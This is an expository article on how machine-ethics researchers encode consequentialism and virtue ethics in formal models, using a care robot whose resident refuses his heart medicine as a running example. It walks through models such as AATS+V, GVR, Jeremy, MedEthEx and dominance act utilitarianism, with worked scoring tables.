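# Encoding virtue ethics and consequentialism in formal models for machine moral reasoning

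## What has to be specified before a machine can apply an ethical theory

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make programs choose in ways people would accept as moral. Some researchers train a program on records of human moral judgements. Others take an ethical theory from philosophy and encode it in the program. An encoding is a formal model that represents the theory using data and a rule for choosing.

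In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) found many programs built on consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, but few if any built on virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Virtue ethics in autonomous agents*, still called virtue ethics the least implemented of the major theories. Philosophers wrote both theories for human readers, who can fill in much that the theories leave unstated. A program can't, so most of the work of encoding either theory is specifying what those readers would fill in.

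### Consequentialism

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. Its best-known form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who wanted acts to produce as much happiness as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits the classic version into eleven claims, most of them logically independent, so a philosopher can accept some and reject others. A programmer has to take a position on most of these claims, and four questions cover the ones that matter most for an encoding.

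A consequentialist theory must specify which outcomes count. Bentham counted only pleasure and pain, and he accepted the implication that a trivial game is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. The standard reply is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that gives its users the illusion of living any life they like. If pleasure were all that mattered, it would be irrational to refuse the machine, but refusing does not seem irrational. Some consequentialists therefore count satisfied preferences instead of pleasures. Others are pluralists, who count several goods, such as friendship, freedom, knowledge and justice. Pluralism is closest to the usual approach in machine ethics, where researchers assess actions and states by values, which are abstract goods such as safety or privacy. An action promotes a value when it raises the degree to which the world satisfies that value,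 and demotes it when it lowers that degree.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an act's rightness depends on its actual or expected outcomes. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes. She acted wrongly, though without blame, if actual consequences are the standard, but rightly if reasonably expected consequences are. A program has to choose before the outcome is known, so it can only work from a forecast, whichever standard its designer prefers for judging the choice afterwards.

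The designer also needs to specify how to add up good and bad consequences. Classic utilitarians subtract the total bad from the total good across everyone the act affects, giving each person's benefit the same weight. This sum can favour a large population of worse-off people over a smaller, happier one, so some utilitarians use the average instead. Prioritarians give extra weight to those who are badly off. A pluralist must also combine different values, and the choice of arithmetic is a moral choice. If the designer writes a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome one number, by summing scores across values, a large enough gain in comfort can make up for a loss of privacy. A consequentialist can instead rank violations of rights above every other kind of harm, so that no amount of happiness outweighs a violation. Some consequentialists deny that certain values are comparable at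 all, in which case a program could not compute a single number for an outcome.

Last, a designer must specify whether the theory requires the best outcome or only one that is good enough. Classical utilitarians require the best. Under a maximizing theory, Turri writes in *Satisficing*, "only the best is good enough", and anything less is wrong. This standard is so demanding that it is wrong to spend 100 dollars on new shoes while the old pair is still usable, because the money could have gone to a charity that saves lives. Satisficing consequentialists accept any act that does enough good. The two rules can permit different actions given the same scores, so a designer who has scored every outcome must still choose a rule before the program can determine which actions are permitted.

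Critics have long objected that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act. Most consequentialists answer that their theory is a standard of rightness, not a method for making decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with golfers, who need not calculate the physical forces on the ball to plan a shot. This answer works well enough for people, who can fall back on habits and intuitions, but a program needs a method, so someone has to decide how far ahead it predicts consequences and which ones it ignores. Someone also has to specify a sensible goal, because the program would maximize whatever it was given. On a broad definition, even the theory that acts are right when they increase the number of goats in Texas is consequentialist.

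### Virtue ethics

Virtue ethicists start from the character of the person who acts. The tradition goes back to Plato and Aristotle in Greece and to Confucius and Mencius in China, and modern versions still rely on three Greek concepts.

The central concept in virtue ethics is *arete*, meaning excellence or virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), a virtue is a deep-seated disposition that governs what a person notices, values, feels, wants and does, and for what reasons. A trader who avoids cheating because honesty is good for business, or for fear of discovery, acts as an honest trader would but lacks the virtue. An honest person avoids telling a lie because it would be a lie. A single good act, or even a run of similar ones, is therefore weak evidence of virtue. Virtue also comes in degrees, and Aristotle's followers distinguish the person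 who does right gladly from the one who must first overcome a temptation to do otherwise.

Phronesis, or practical wisdom, turns good intentions into good conduct. A kind child often makes things worse because the child does not know what will help. A practically wise adult can foresee from experience how people will react, and can see which features of a situation matter most, or that only one of them matters at all. This is the capacity a programmer would most like to have in written form, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no detailed specification of it has yet appeared.

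Eudaimonia means flourishing, or living well as a human being. It differs from feeling happy because people can be wrong about whether they are flourishing, just as they can be wrong about their health. Programming a machine to maximize flourishing would misrepresent the theory, because most virtue ethicists regard acting virtuously as part of flourishing rather than as a means to a separate state. A designer who defined flourishing first and then scored actions by how much of it they produced would have written a consequentialist program with an Aristotelian list of goods. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek apply the term only to humans. On their account, the machine has no flourishing of its own, and its decisions should serve the flourishing of people.

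Virtue ethicists have their own reason to doubt that a program could apply their theory. When virtue ethics revived in the twentieth century, its defenders attacked the ambition to write ethics down as a code that would give the right answer in every case and that even a person without virtue could apply correctly. A program is a very clear example of a user without virtue. Critics complained that without such a code, virtue ethics could offer no guidance. Later writers, including Rosalind Hursthouse, replied that it offers rules such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable", along with a long list of words for vices, each of which names something to avoid. These rules guide people, but they help a program much less because applying them already requires the ability to tell a charitable act from an uncharitable one.

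The third major approach, duty-based or deontological ethics, judges an act by whether it follows rules, whatever its results. Immanuel Kant's test is whether everyone could act on the same principle. If everyone made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop lending, so making such a promise is wrong. In simple systems, a programmer can enforce a rule like this by deleting the forbidden action from the program's list of options.

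### The weakly ethical agent

If virtue requires the right reasons and feelings, a program of this kind may seem incapable of it. Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, therefore sets a less demanding standard. His weakly ethical agent is a program that behaves as an ethical person would, with the ethics supplied by its designer. He adapts the idea from Marvin Minsky's definition of artificial intelligence, which is also based on what a machine produces rather than how it thinks. The agent does no moral reasoning of its own. The designer chooses the utility function, the rules, or the priorities among values, and is responsible for that choice.

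Bench-Capon leaves out motive and moral understanding for practical reasons. He argues that society needs machines that behave acceptably now, and that engineers can already build weakly ethical agents, while agents that reason about ethics for themselves may be far off. The restriction also lets him avoid the question of whether people could accept a morality that a machine had developed around its own, very different needs. He admits that the result is limited, since a rule-following program does not discover its rules or obey them out of respect for the moral law, both of which matter a great deal to Kant.

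A program's lack of motives matters less for consequentialism than for some forms of virtue ethics. On most versions of consequentialism, the motive behind an act has no bearing on whether the act was right. Virtue ethicists differ on this point. Michael Slote explains the rightness of an act by the actual motives of the person who performs it, so on his view a program without motives could never act rightly. Linda Zagzebski instead considers whether a virtuously motivated person would perform an act of that sort, which allows an agent to do the right thing without the right reasons. On her view, a weakly ethical agent can do what a virtuous person would do, but it cannot be virtuous.

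Zurek and Stachura-Zurek accept much the same restriction. In their approach, designers declare the virtues in advance, and the program neither learns them nor deliberates about them. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek acknowledge that some philosophers consider such deliberation central to virtue ethics.

### Why consequentialism looks easier to program

Even with motives set aside, consequentialism looks more tractable than virtue ethics. A consequentialist program needs a function that evaluates outcomes and a search procedure that finds the outcomes of each action. Bench-Capon observes that chess programs have just these two parts, and they play very well. Virtue ethicists evaluate character, which is not represented in a chess position. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, judges that formalizing character would take significant progress in both philosophy and computing.

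Singh also thinks consequentialism is harder than it looks. To evaluate even one consequence, a program needs a description of the world before and after the event, and the calculation grows with the number of people the act affects. She is arguing for Kant's test, which applies only to the principle behind an act, so she has a reason to emphasize the difficulties of rival theories. But Bench-Capon, who is not arguing for Kant, has a similar worry. A chess program can list every legal move, and its designer can assume that the opponent wants to win. Outside the game, a program often lacks information about what other people can do, let alone what they want.

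An encoding of virtue ethics also needs forecasts of what each action will bring about, because a virtuous person who ignored consequences would be reckless. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek concede that their model is partly consequentialist for this reason. Encodings of virtue ethics and consequentialism can share many components, and they differ mainly in how they use the forecasts.

### The designer's four steps

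Whatever the theory, the designer has to describe the situation, score the options by value, set a rule for choosing among them, and check the result against the theory. The situation might be a care robot finding that the person it looks after has missed a dose of medicine.

The description lists the facts the program can distinguish and the actions open to it, such as waiting, giving a reminder or alerting someone. The program cannot take into account anything the designer leaves out. If the description does not distinguish a forgotten dose from a refused one, the robot will treat them alike, and adding an ethical theory later will not correct this.

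Scoring records how far each option promotes or demotes values such as safety and privacy, but it does not yet determine what to do. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) similarly separates a theory of the good, made up of values and moral rules, from a theory of the right, which identifies an acceptable option in a particular case. For example, if a starving orphan takes an apple from a supermarket, the theft can remain bad under the theory of the good and still be acceptable under the theory of the right.

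The encodings differ in their rule of choice, which turns scores into an action. A maximizing consequentialist takes the option with the highest total. For virtue, researchers have three main candidates. Bench-Capon uses an ordering, in which the designer ranks the values and the higher-ranked value prevails in a conflict. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek use thresholds, the minimum levels to which an acceptable option must satisfy the relevant values. The third candidate is a learned disposition, a way of choosing that the program would pick up from experience with exemplars, agents whose conduct others admire and learn from.

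Finally, the designer needs an independent idea of what the theory implies to check the program against, because a program can follow its rule perfectly and still misrepresent the theory. Singh drew on the scholarly literature on Kant to list properties that a Kantian system ought to have, such as obligations never contradicting one another, and used theorem-proving software to test whether her encoding had them. She could do this partly because Kantians largely agree on what Kant's test means. Virtue ethicists still argue about which traits are virtues and what each involves, so a designer who wanted similar tests for virtue would first have to take sides.

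## Describing the situation: states, actions and scores for values

Suppose the care robot's resident has not forgotten his heart medicine but refuses to take it. The robot has four options:

- A: send his full medical record to a monitoring service and leave the choice to him.
- B: call his family and stream the camera to them until he takes the medicine.
- C: tell the nurse that he missed a dose, and nothing else.
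- D: promise him that it will tell nobody.

His safety, autonomy (control over his own treatment) and privacy are at stake. Bench-Capon and Zurek, who disagree about how to encode virtue, also describe such a situation differently. Bench-Capon's model records whether an action promotes or demotes each value, while Zurek's records how far each option satisfies it.

### Signs on transitions

Bench-Capon works with an action-based alternating transition system with values, or AATS+V. A transition system is a model made of states and of the actions that lead from one state to another. Wooldridge and van der Hoek described the version without values in 2005, for systems in which several agents act at the same time. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, added the values. In Bench-Capon's later definition, an AATS+V consists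 of:

- a finite set of states, Q, one of which, q₀, is the initial state;
- a set of basic facts, Φ, and a function π that gives the facts true in each state;
- a set of agents, Ag, each with its own set of actions;
- a precondition function, ρ, that gives the states in which an agent can perform each action;
- a transition function, τ, that takes a state and a joint action (one action from each agent) and gives the next state;
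- a set of values, V, and a function δ that labels the transition between two states +, − or = for each value, according to whether the transition promotes the value, demotes it or does neither.

In the robot example, the basic facts might include "the resident has taken today's dose" and "the nurse knows that the resident missed a dose". The robot's actions are options A to D, and the resident's are taking the medicine and refusing it. A precondition of option C might be that a nurse is on duty.

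Joint actions matter because the robot controls only its own part of them. If it tells the nurse, the resident may then take his medicine or still refuse it, and the two outcomes are different states. The transitions to them can have different labels for safety, although the robot did the same thing in both. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions for challenging an argument for an action, and one of them is whether the other agent is guaranteed to do its part. Eight concern which states, actions and values belong in the model and what the actions lead to, so people can disagree about a case before they rank the values.

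The labels attach to transitions because the same state can be a gain for one person and a loss for another. Ending up with 100 dollars promotes wealth only if you had less before.

In the 2007 model, the designer assigned the labels without giving reasons. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *States, Goals and Values*, replaced them with rules that compute the labels from the facts. In one of their examples, Mary and Jane can each take a better job in Australia while their partners stay in Britain. Jane's rule is that success promotes happiness, while Mary's is that separation from her partner demotes it. They agree on all the facts, but the move gets a + for happiness under Jane's rule and a − under Mary's. Because the rules are explicit, the women can argue about them, which is more productive than arguing about a label with no reason behind it.

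Bench-Capon allows a label to reflect the action itself, if the action has intrinsic value, but the formal definition of δ takes only two states and a value as inputs. Suppose the robot could either coax the resident or stream video of him to his family, and both actions ended in a state described only as "he has taken today's dose". Both would get the same label for privacy. To tell them apart, the designer would have to add a fact such as "his family watched him" to the state that follows streaming.

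### Degrees of satisfaction

Zurek's model is called GVR, for goals, values and reasoning. Zurek and Mokkas (2021) explain it in *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents* with the example of John, who is thirsty and in a bar. A state of affairs is a complete set of facts, and exactly one state is true at a time. An action paired with the state in which John performs it leads to one result. For example, drinking a lager while thirsty leads to being satisfied. Both states and these pairs count as "situations" in GVR, so John can compare drinking the lager with staying as he is.

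Each situation x promotes each value v to some degree, written v(x). Drinking the lager promotes John's happiness more than staying thirsty does, but it promotes his frugality less. GVR therefore needs a second kind of ordering to reach a decision, one that compares whole sets of degrees. John prefers the lager's combination of more happiness and less frugality.

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek point out that a degree in GVR covers the action and its circumstances as well as the result. Streaming and coaxing can therefore have different privacy scores even if they end in the same state. The definitions contain no joint actions. An action in a given state has a single result, so the designer has to guess what everyone else will do and include that guess in the result.

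GVR does not require the degrees to be numbers, but numbers are convenient. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1. Each option's signs show how it compares with the present state on safety, autonomy and privacy, in that order.

| | Safety | Autonomy | Privacy | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | |
| A: full record to monitoring service, choice left to him | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | + + − |
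| B: call family, stream camera until he takes it | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | + − − |
| C: tell nurse only that he missed a dose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | + − − |
| D: promise silence | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | − + + |

Option A raises the resident's safety score because the service can send help if his heart gets worse, and lowers his privacy score because strangers would have his whole medical history. Option D slightly lowers his safety score because the promise would stop the robot from raising the alarm later.

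A program can work out the signs from the scores, but not the scores from the signs, because the signs omit the size of each effect. B and C have the same signs, yet B lowers autonomy and privacy by 0.4 each and raises safety by 0.7, while C lowers autonomy and privacy by only 0.1 each and raises safety by 0.3. A program that has only the signs therefore has no basis for choosing between streaming a man's refusal to his family and telling a nurse one fact. It would also treat D's small loss of safety as the same kind of thing as B's large loss of autonomy.

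An AATS+V can make up some of this loss. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *States, Goals and Values* lets the labelling rules refer to quantities such as income and free time, and to a level above which more of a good makes no difference. Under such a rule, a fall counts as a demotion only if it ends below that level. If the designer set the level at 0.4 for both autonomy and privacy, C would get = on both, because its scores stay at 0.5, and B would keep its two minuses. A's gain in autonomy would also become =, since the resident already has enough. This separates B from C, but only because the designer already had the quantities.

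### What the designer has to supply

Both models require a lot of work. In the original AATS+V, the designer had to declare a label for every possible transition and every value, and Zurek and Mokkas note that there can be many more transitions than states. Ten true-or-false facts give up to 1,024 states and more than a million ordered pairs of states. Most of those pairs will not correspond to a real action, but someone still has to work out which ones do. Labelling rules reduce this work considerably because one rule can cover thousands of transitions.

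The original GVR model had a similar problem with orderings. The robot's case has five situations, counting the present state, and three values, which makes fifteen degrees. If the degrees are not numbers, the designer has to say which situation does better on each value and then which combinations of degrees are preferable overall. This is manageable for five situations, but Zurek and Mokkas consider it a serious disadvantage for realistic problems. They replaced the declared orderings with numbers that a computer can compare, so the designer supplies scores and weights instead. They think this is easier, but they also say that it is an open problem which kind of knowledge is easier to obtain.

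### Where the scores come from

The designer can write the scores by hand, as in the table. This makes clear who is responsible for them and lets anyone inspect them. However, it only works for options the designer thought of in advance, and a number like 0.3 can look more exact than the judgement behind it.

When a value depends on something measurable, a formula can produce the score. Zurek and Mokkas, in *Modeling value-based reasoning for autonomous agents*, suggest this default:

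score = (reading − minimum) / (maximum + ε − minimum)

Here ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the score below 1, on the assumption that nothing can satisfy a value completely. If higher readings are worse, the score is 1 minus this fraction. The designer has to choose the maximum, so the score depends partly on the designer's judgment. Suppose the robot scores privacy by how many people learn about the missed dose, and three people do. The privacy score is about 0.7 if the maximum is ten people, and about 0.97 if it is a hundred. Counting people is also a crude measure, because it treats a nurse who learns one fact the same as a stranger who reads an entire medical record.

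A third option is to ask the people the robot serves. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, want personal software that carries a profile of its user's moral preferences. They separate hard ethics, which covers what the law and basic safety require, from soft ethics, which covers the remaining choices. In one of their examples, which is close to the resident's case, a care robot has to keep all its patients safe but should not force a patient to take a pill if doing so would injure her dignity. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, also start from an agent's value profile, in a model based on STRIPS, a notation for automated planning.

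To build the profile, Donati and colleagues start from an existing questionnaire with thirteen everyday scenarios, such as whether to pick ripe fruit in a private park when the gate is open and nobody is around. People say what they would do and justify it by rating four parameters from 1 to 5. Donati and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters may be too coarse and that some of the wording is loaded. They also emphasize that moral dispositions depend on context, so a kind person under stress may be cold to colleagues. This seems like a big problem for the robot, because a man who gives relaxed answers about fruit and queues may feel very differently about his heart medicine. Someone would also still have to turn the answers, which cover only what people would do and why, into a privacy score for option C.

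The most ambitious option is a learned estimator, a program that takes a description of a situation and predicts its scores. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek see this as a possible classification or regression task (regression means predicting a number from data). They think the key challenge for machine ethics is evaluating the available decisions, not ethical reasoning itself. They leave open whether such an estimator is feasible.

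Their uncertainty is understandable. An estimator needs examples that already have scores, so people would have to agree on how private or how safe thousands of situations are. They also want the ethical reasoning to run on explicit knowledge because machine learning systems tend to be black boxes, yet they are willing to use machine learning to predict results and score options. If a black box produced the 0.3 for privacy, the robot could explain exactly how it used that score but not where it came from.

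Language models could serve as estimators because they can read a description in plain English, but they don't always agree with one another. In *Advancing Automated Ethical Profiling in SE*, Migliarini, Memon and colleagues (2025) gave sixteen models thirty short statements about everyday moral choices. Each model had to pick the ethical theory that best framed the action, decide whether the action was acceptable under that theory, and explain why. Average agreement was 73.3 percent on the theory and 86.7 percent on acceptability. When a freelancer pirated expensive software to finish an urgent job, no more than six models chose the same theory, but fifteen judged the act unacceptable.

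These figures are encouraging for anyone who needs only a yes or no, but they measure how much the models agree with one another, and models trained on similar text could all make the same mistake. Migliarini and colleagues put the same statements to three ethicists, who sometimes framed an act differently. When a person helps a postal clerk hand out queue numbers, the most common choice was utilitarianism among the models and virtue ethics among the ethicists, though everyone approved of the act. The task also did not involve degrees, so a model that reliably calls B unacceptable and C acceptable still does not provide the scores of 0.2 and 0.5 that GVR needs.

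### Are the scores comparable?

Assigning signs requires very little comparison. To give C a minus for privacy, the designer only has to know that the resident has less privacy after C than before, and does not have to compare privacy with safety.

Scores encourage that comparison because they put every value on the same scale. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek say that degrees of different values are incompatible in theory, but that people compare them in practice all the time. This is true, but the designer still has to decide whether 0.5 on safety is worth as much as 0.5 on privacy. Zurek and Mokkas handle this with a weight function for each value, which converts a raw score into a relative one. If the function for privacy halves the score, A's 0.3 becomes 0.15. They then combine the relative scores a and b of two values as a + b − ab, so two relative scores of 0.5 make 0.75.

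Zurek and Mokkas admit that constant weights are "a far cry from the way humans reason". How much people care about a value depends on who they are, on outside circumstances and on how much of it they already have, so the model allows more complicated weight functions. That seems psychologically right to me, but someone has to specify each function, and the combined score is meaningless unless the weights are right.

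Within a single value, GVR only requires the scores to give an order. On safety, the order from worst to best is D, the present state, C, A, B. Changing C's score from 0.5 to 0.3 and A's from 0.8 to 0.4 would leave that order and every sign in the table unchanged, but any rule that adds scores together could give a different answer. Adding scores only makes sense if equal steps on the scale stand for equal amounts of safety, which is a much stronger claim than that A is safer than C.

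Comparisons between people are harder still. Bench-Capon points out that people have no common utility function, because how good an outcome is depends on each person's goals and aspirations. The table scores outcomes only for the resident. Under B, his family might be relieved to know what is going on or upset at having to watch, but the table includes neither reaction. When Bench-Capon models two agents, he marks each label with the agent whose value the transition promotes or demotes. A designer could do the same with scores, but the table would need another set of columns for each person.

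### What happens when the model is incomplete

Suppose the resident's doctor told him this morning to stop taking the medicine, but the robot's model has no fact that records this. The robot can't tell whether he is being stubborn or following medical advice, just as it couldn't tell a forgotten dose from a refused one. Option B would get 0.9 for safety in both cases, although in one it pressures him into taking a drug his doctor told him to stop taking.

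A missing action causes a different kind of problem. The robot's list does not include asking the resident why he refuses, which many people would do first, so the robot will never ask, even if its scores for A to D are perfectly accurate. A learned estimator could in principle score a new option, but someone or something would have to propose it first.

Bench-Capon argues that consequentialism works well in a program only if the designer can provide a complete and reliable transition diagram. He illustrates the danger with a fable in which a hungry grasshopper has a gun that was not in the ant's model. A person would see the gun and adapt, but building that ability into software is far more difficult. Zurek's model has the same weakness, because its states and actions also come from a list. Making the list longer creates another problem, because GVR needs a third state for any two states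 of affairs that can hold together, and the number of combinations can grow very quickly.

The model can also leave out later consequences. Atkinson and Bench-Capon acknowledge that their original arguments covered only one step ahead. Option B may get today's dose into the resident but also lead him to unplug the camera tomorrow, and a one-step model would include only the dose.

Comparing two models can at least reveal that something is missing. In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon, one agent's model has three basic facts and another's has only two of them, so the second agent cannot distinguish some states that the first can. The second agent, despite having the poorer model, can then object that the first agent's initial state does not exist and that some of its actions are impossible. The disagreement shows that the models differ, but someone still has to look at the world to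 find out which is wrong.

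## Encoding consequentialism as the choice of the best outcome

Once a designer has described the situation and scored its outcomes, a consequentialist program needs only a short calculation. The program:

1. lists the available actions;
2. predicts the possible outcomes of each action, with a probability for each outcome;
3. scores every outcome for each affected person on each value;
4. multiplies each score by the value's weight and the outcome's probability, and adds up the products;
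5. takes the action with the highest total.

The total is the action's expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × weight(value) × score(outcome, person, value)

The sum runs over all outcomes, people and values. A weight sets how much a point of one value counts relative to a point of another. A satisficing program would compute the same sum but accept any total that was high enough.

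The care robot's table is a simple case, because each option has one outcome and the scores cover only the resident. With a weight of 1 for each value, the totals are 2.0 for A, 1.9 for D, 1.5 for C and 1.3 for B. The robot therefore chooses A, sending the resident's full medical record to the monitoring service and leaving the choice to him. A's high scores for safety and autonomy make up for its low privacy score.

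This result is fragile because it can change with the designer's weights even when the facts about the man and his medicine stay the same. If the designer raises the weight of privacy from 1 to 1.2, D scores 2.08 and A scores 2.06, so the robot promises to tell nobody instead of sending the man's whole record to strangers. If safety has a weight of 10 and the other weights stay at 1, B scores 9.4 and A scores 9.2, so the robot streams the camera to his family.

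### Jeremy, a program that adds up pleasure

An early program of this kind was Jeremy, named after Bentham. The project site Machine Ethics dates it to 2004. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy as an implementation of hedonistic act utilitarianism, which judges each act separately by Bentham's standard of net pleasure.

The user of Jeremy enters each action and the name of each person it affects. For each person, the user rates the effect on a five-level scale from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and says whether it is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The program converts the levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products for each action and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it displays them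 all, because they are equally correct under the theory.

Suppose the user enters two of the robot's options. Streaming video to the family as the resident refuses his medicine (B) is very likely to be very displeasurable for him, which gives 0.8 × −2 = −1.6. His son and daughter are each somewhat likely to find it somewhat pleasurable, because they will know what is going on. That adds 0.5 each, for a total of −0.6. Telling the nurse (C) is somewhat likely to be somewhat displeasurable for him and makes no difference to her, so its total is −0.5, and Jeremy recommends C. The recommendation depends on how many children he has, since with three who felt this way, B's total would be −0.1 and Jeremy would recommend B.

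Jeremy simplifies even Bentham's theory. According to Lander University's summary, Bentham's factors include the intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time of a pleasure, and its tendency to lead to more pleasure or to pain. Jeremy keeps intensity and certainty. It leaves out duration, so an hour of embarrassment counts as much as a month of it unless the user picks a stronger level to compensate. A fuller version of the algorithm also multiplies by duration.

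Anderson and colleagues think an ideal version of such a program could follow the theory better than people do, because it would do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. They add the demanding condition that the machine must have the same data a person would need. Jeremy's user lists the actions, predicts their effects and estimates the pleasure, so the program carries out only the last two of the five steps. Anderson and Anderson (2011) later wrote in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* that their early work had established that a program can compute the ethically correct action using a well-known theory. This is true of the computation, but the user had to do the difficult part.

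By 2006 they had moved on from hedonistic act utilitarianism, for ethical rather than technical reasons. The theory could permit killing one person to save five, which most ethicists reject. They switched to a theory with several duties, in which a stronger duty can override a weaker one.

Their next program, MedEthEx, dealt with a dilemma close to the robot's, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program represents each action by how far it satisfies or violates the duties to avoid harm, do good and respect autonomy. In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although he will probably die without it. The correct answer was to accept his decision, since it was fully autonomous. From four such cases, the program learned a principle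 that covered the rest of the 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues had it learn logical rules instead of a weight for each duty because they thought weights could not express how the duties relate to one another.

### Separate modules for causes, the good and the right

Jeremy has no model of how an action brings about pleasure or pain. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia wanted a program to work out the moral status of an action from its causes and effects. In *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), they used answer set programming, a kind of logic programming in which a solver finds the conclusions that follow from a set of rules. Some rules are defaults, such as the rule that an action is permissible unless another rule makes it impermissible.

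Their framework has four modules:

- The action model tracks what is true over time, using a notation called the event calculus. A fact normally becomes true when an event starts it and stays true until another event ends it. Some events are actions, while others happen automatically as soon as their preconditions hold.
- The causal model links these facts and events into chains. An event causes a fact by starting it, and a fact helps cause an event by being one of its preconditions.
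- The model of the good contains the values or rights that matter and gives each event a weight. For every value an event affects, the program multiplies the number of people involved by the weight of their group and the weight of the value. It then subtracts the bad effects from the good ones.
- The model of the right uses the causal chains and, for consequentialist theories, the weights to decide which actions are permissible.

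The act-utilitarian version of the last module is a short rule that makes an action impermissible if another action has a greater total weight. Boissier and colleagues also separate a theory of the good from a theory of the right, but here a programmer can replace one theory without changing the other.

Berreby and colleagues demonstrate this with a doctor who must choose among three experimental treatments for a severe disease. The table gives the results for 100 patients. Gamma cures 50 people and kills 30, and 30 of those it cures need organs from the people it kills.

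| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Killed | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Total if the good is helpfulness | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Total if the good is respect for the right to life | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Act utilitarianism applies the same rule of choice to both versions of the model of the good. In the first version, curing people is helpful and killing them is harmful, so act utilitarianism permits only Gamma. In the second version, killing violates the right to life, and any event that affects people without violating that right counts as good. Patients who survive uncured therefore count in a treatment's favour, and act utilitarianism permits only Alpha.

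The causal model contains the fact that Gamma's deaths are a means to its cures, but the act-utilitarian rule uses only the totals, so a program can choose Gamma despite having the causal information needed to recognize the objection. Anderson and colleagues had the same problem with killing one person to save five. Berreby and colleagues also encode the doctrine of double effect, which forbids achieving a good effect by means of a bad one, and Gamma is impermissible under that rule.

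Berreby and colleagues hope to have the program, rather than the programmer, do the moral reasoning. They partly succeed, since nobody has to label Gamma as right or wrong in advance. But someone still has to assign the weights, including how much a child's life counts relative to an adult's. They acknowledge that this is not trivial and offer their method as one of many.

### Evaluating rules instead of acts

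Rule utilitarians first ask which rule would have the best consequences if everyone, or nearly everyone, followed it. They then judge each act by whether that rule allows it. If "do not steal" is the best rule, stealing food for a starving child is wrong, even if that theft would do more good than harm.

An encoding needs a list of candidate rules and a score for a world in which people generally follow each one. Predicting what such a world would be like is much harder than predicting the effects of a single act. In one home, option A has the highest total. But if every care robot sent a full medical record to an outside company whenever someone refused a dose, people might start hiding their refusals, and then nobody could help them. The table omits that harm because it covers only one man on one day.

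Berreby and colleagues include a simpler version of rule utilitarianism. The designer groups actions under a rule, and the program adds up their weights. If the total is negative, every action in the group is impermissible. In the medical example, all three treatments fall under the rule of giving uncertain cures. On the helpfulness version, their weights are −5, 5 and 20, which add up to 20, so the program permits all three, including Alpha, which kills more people than it cures.

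This falls short of Berreby and colleagues' definition because the program never compares the rule with an alternative. One alternative, giving only the treatments that cure more people than they kill, would score 25. The result also depends on how treatments are grouped under rules. If each treatment had its own rule, Alpha's total would be −5 and the program would forbid it. The program also counts each treatment once, no matter how often doctors would use it.

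### Dominance: choosing without probabilities

Expected utility requires a probability for every outcome, and a designer may not have reliable ones. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, based what an agent ought to do on dominance, an idea from decision theory that needs no probabilities. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever else happens. The resulting theory is called dominance act utilitarianism.

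In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) model time as a tree that branches into the future. A history is one complete path through the tree, and each history has a numerical value. An action is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. The choices of all the other agents together make up a state. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) explains that these choices can count as a state of nature, like the weather, because the agent cannot influence them.

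An action K′ dominates an action K if, in every state, each history possible under K′ has at least as high a value as each history possible under K. The dominance is strict if K does not also dominate K′. An action is optimal if no other action strictly dominates it, and an agent ought to bring something about if every optimal action guarantees it.

Suppose the robot has chosen option C and has three ways of contacting the nurse. The only thing it doesn't control is whether she checks her messages tonight. Each combination of contact method and whether she checks leads to a single history. The values below are invented, and the expected values assume a 0.9 probability that she checks.

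| | She checks | She doesn't check | Expected value | Optimal under dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page her | 10 | 2 | 9.2 | yes |
| Email her | 8 | 1 | 7.3 | no |
| Leave a note in the chart | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | yes |

Paging is better than emailing in both states, so emailing is not optimal. Neither paging nor leaving a note dominates the other, because paging is better if she checks and the note is better if she doesn't. The robot therefore ought not to email, but it may page her or leave a note. A program that maximizes expected value has to page her, and it ranks the email above the note even though dominance rules out the email and permits the note.

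Dominance does not depend on the probability of 0.9. Paging has the higher expected value only while the probability that she checks is above 0.25, so a designer using expected value who had badly overestimated how often nurses check their messages would get the wrong answer. But dominance often fails to rank actions. If paging could lead to anything from 6 to 10 when she checks, and emailing to anything from 5 to 8, the ranges would overlap and neither action would dominate the other.

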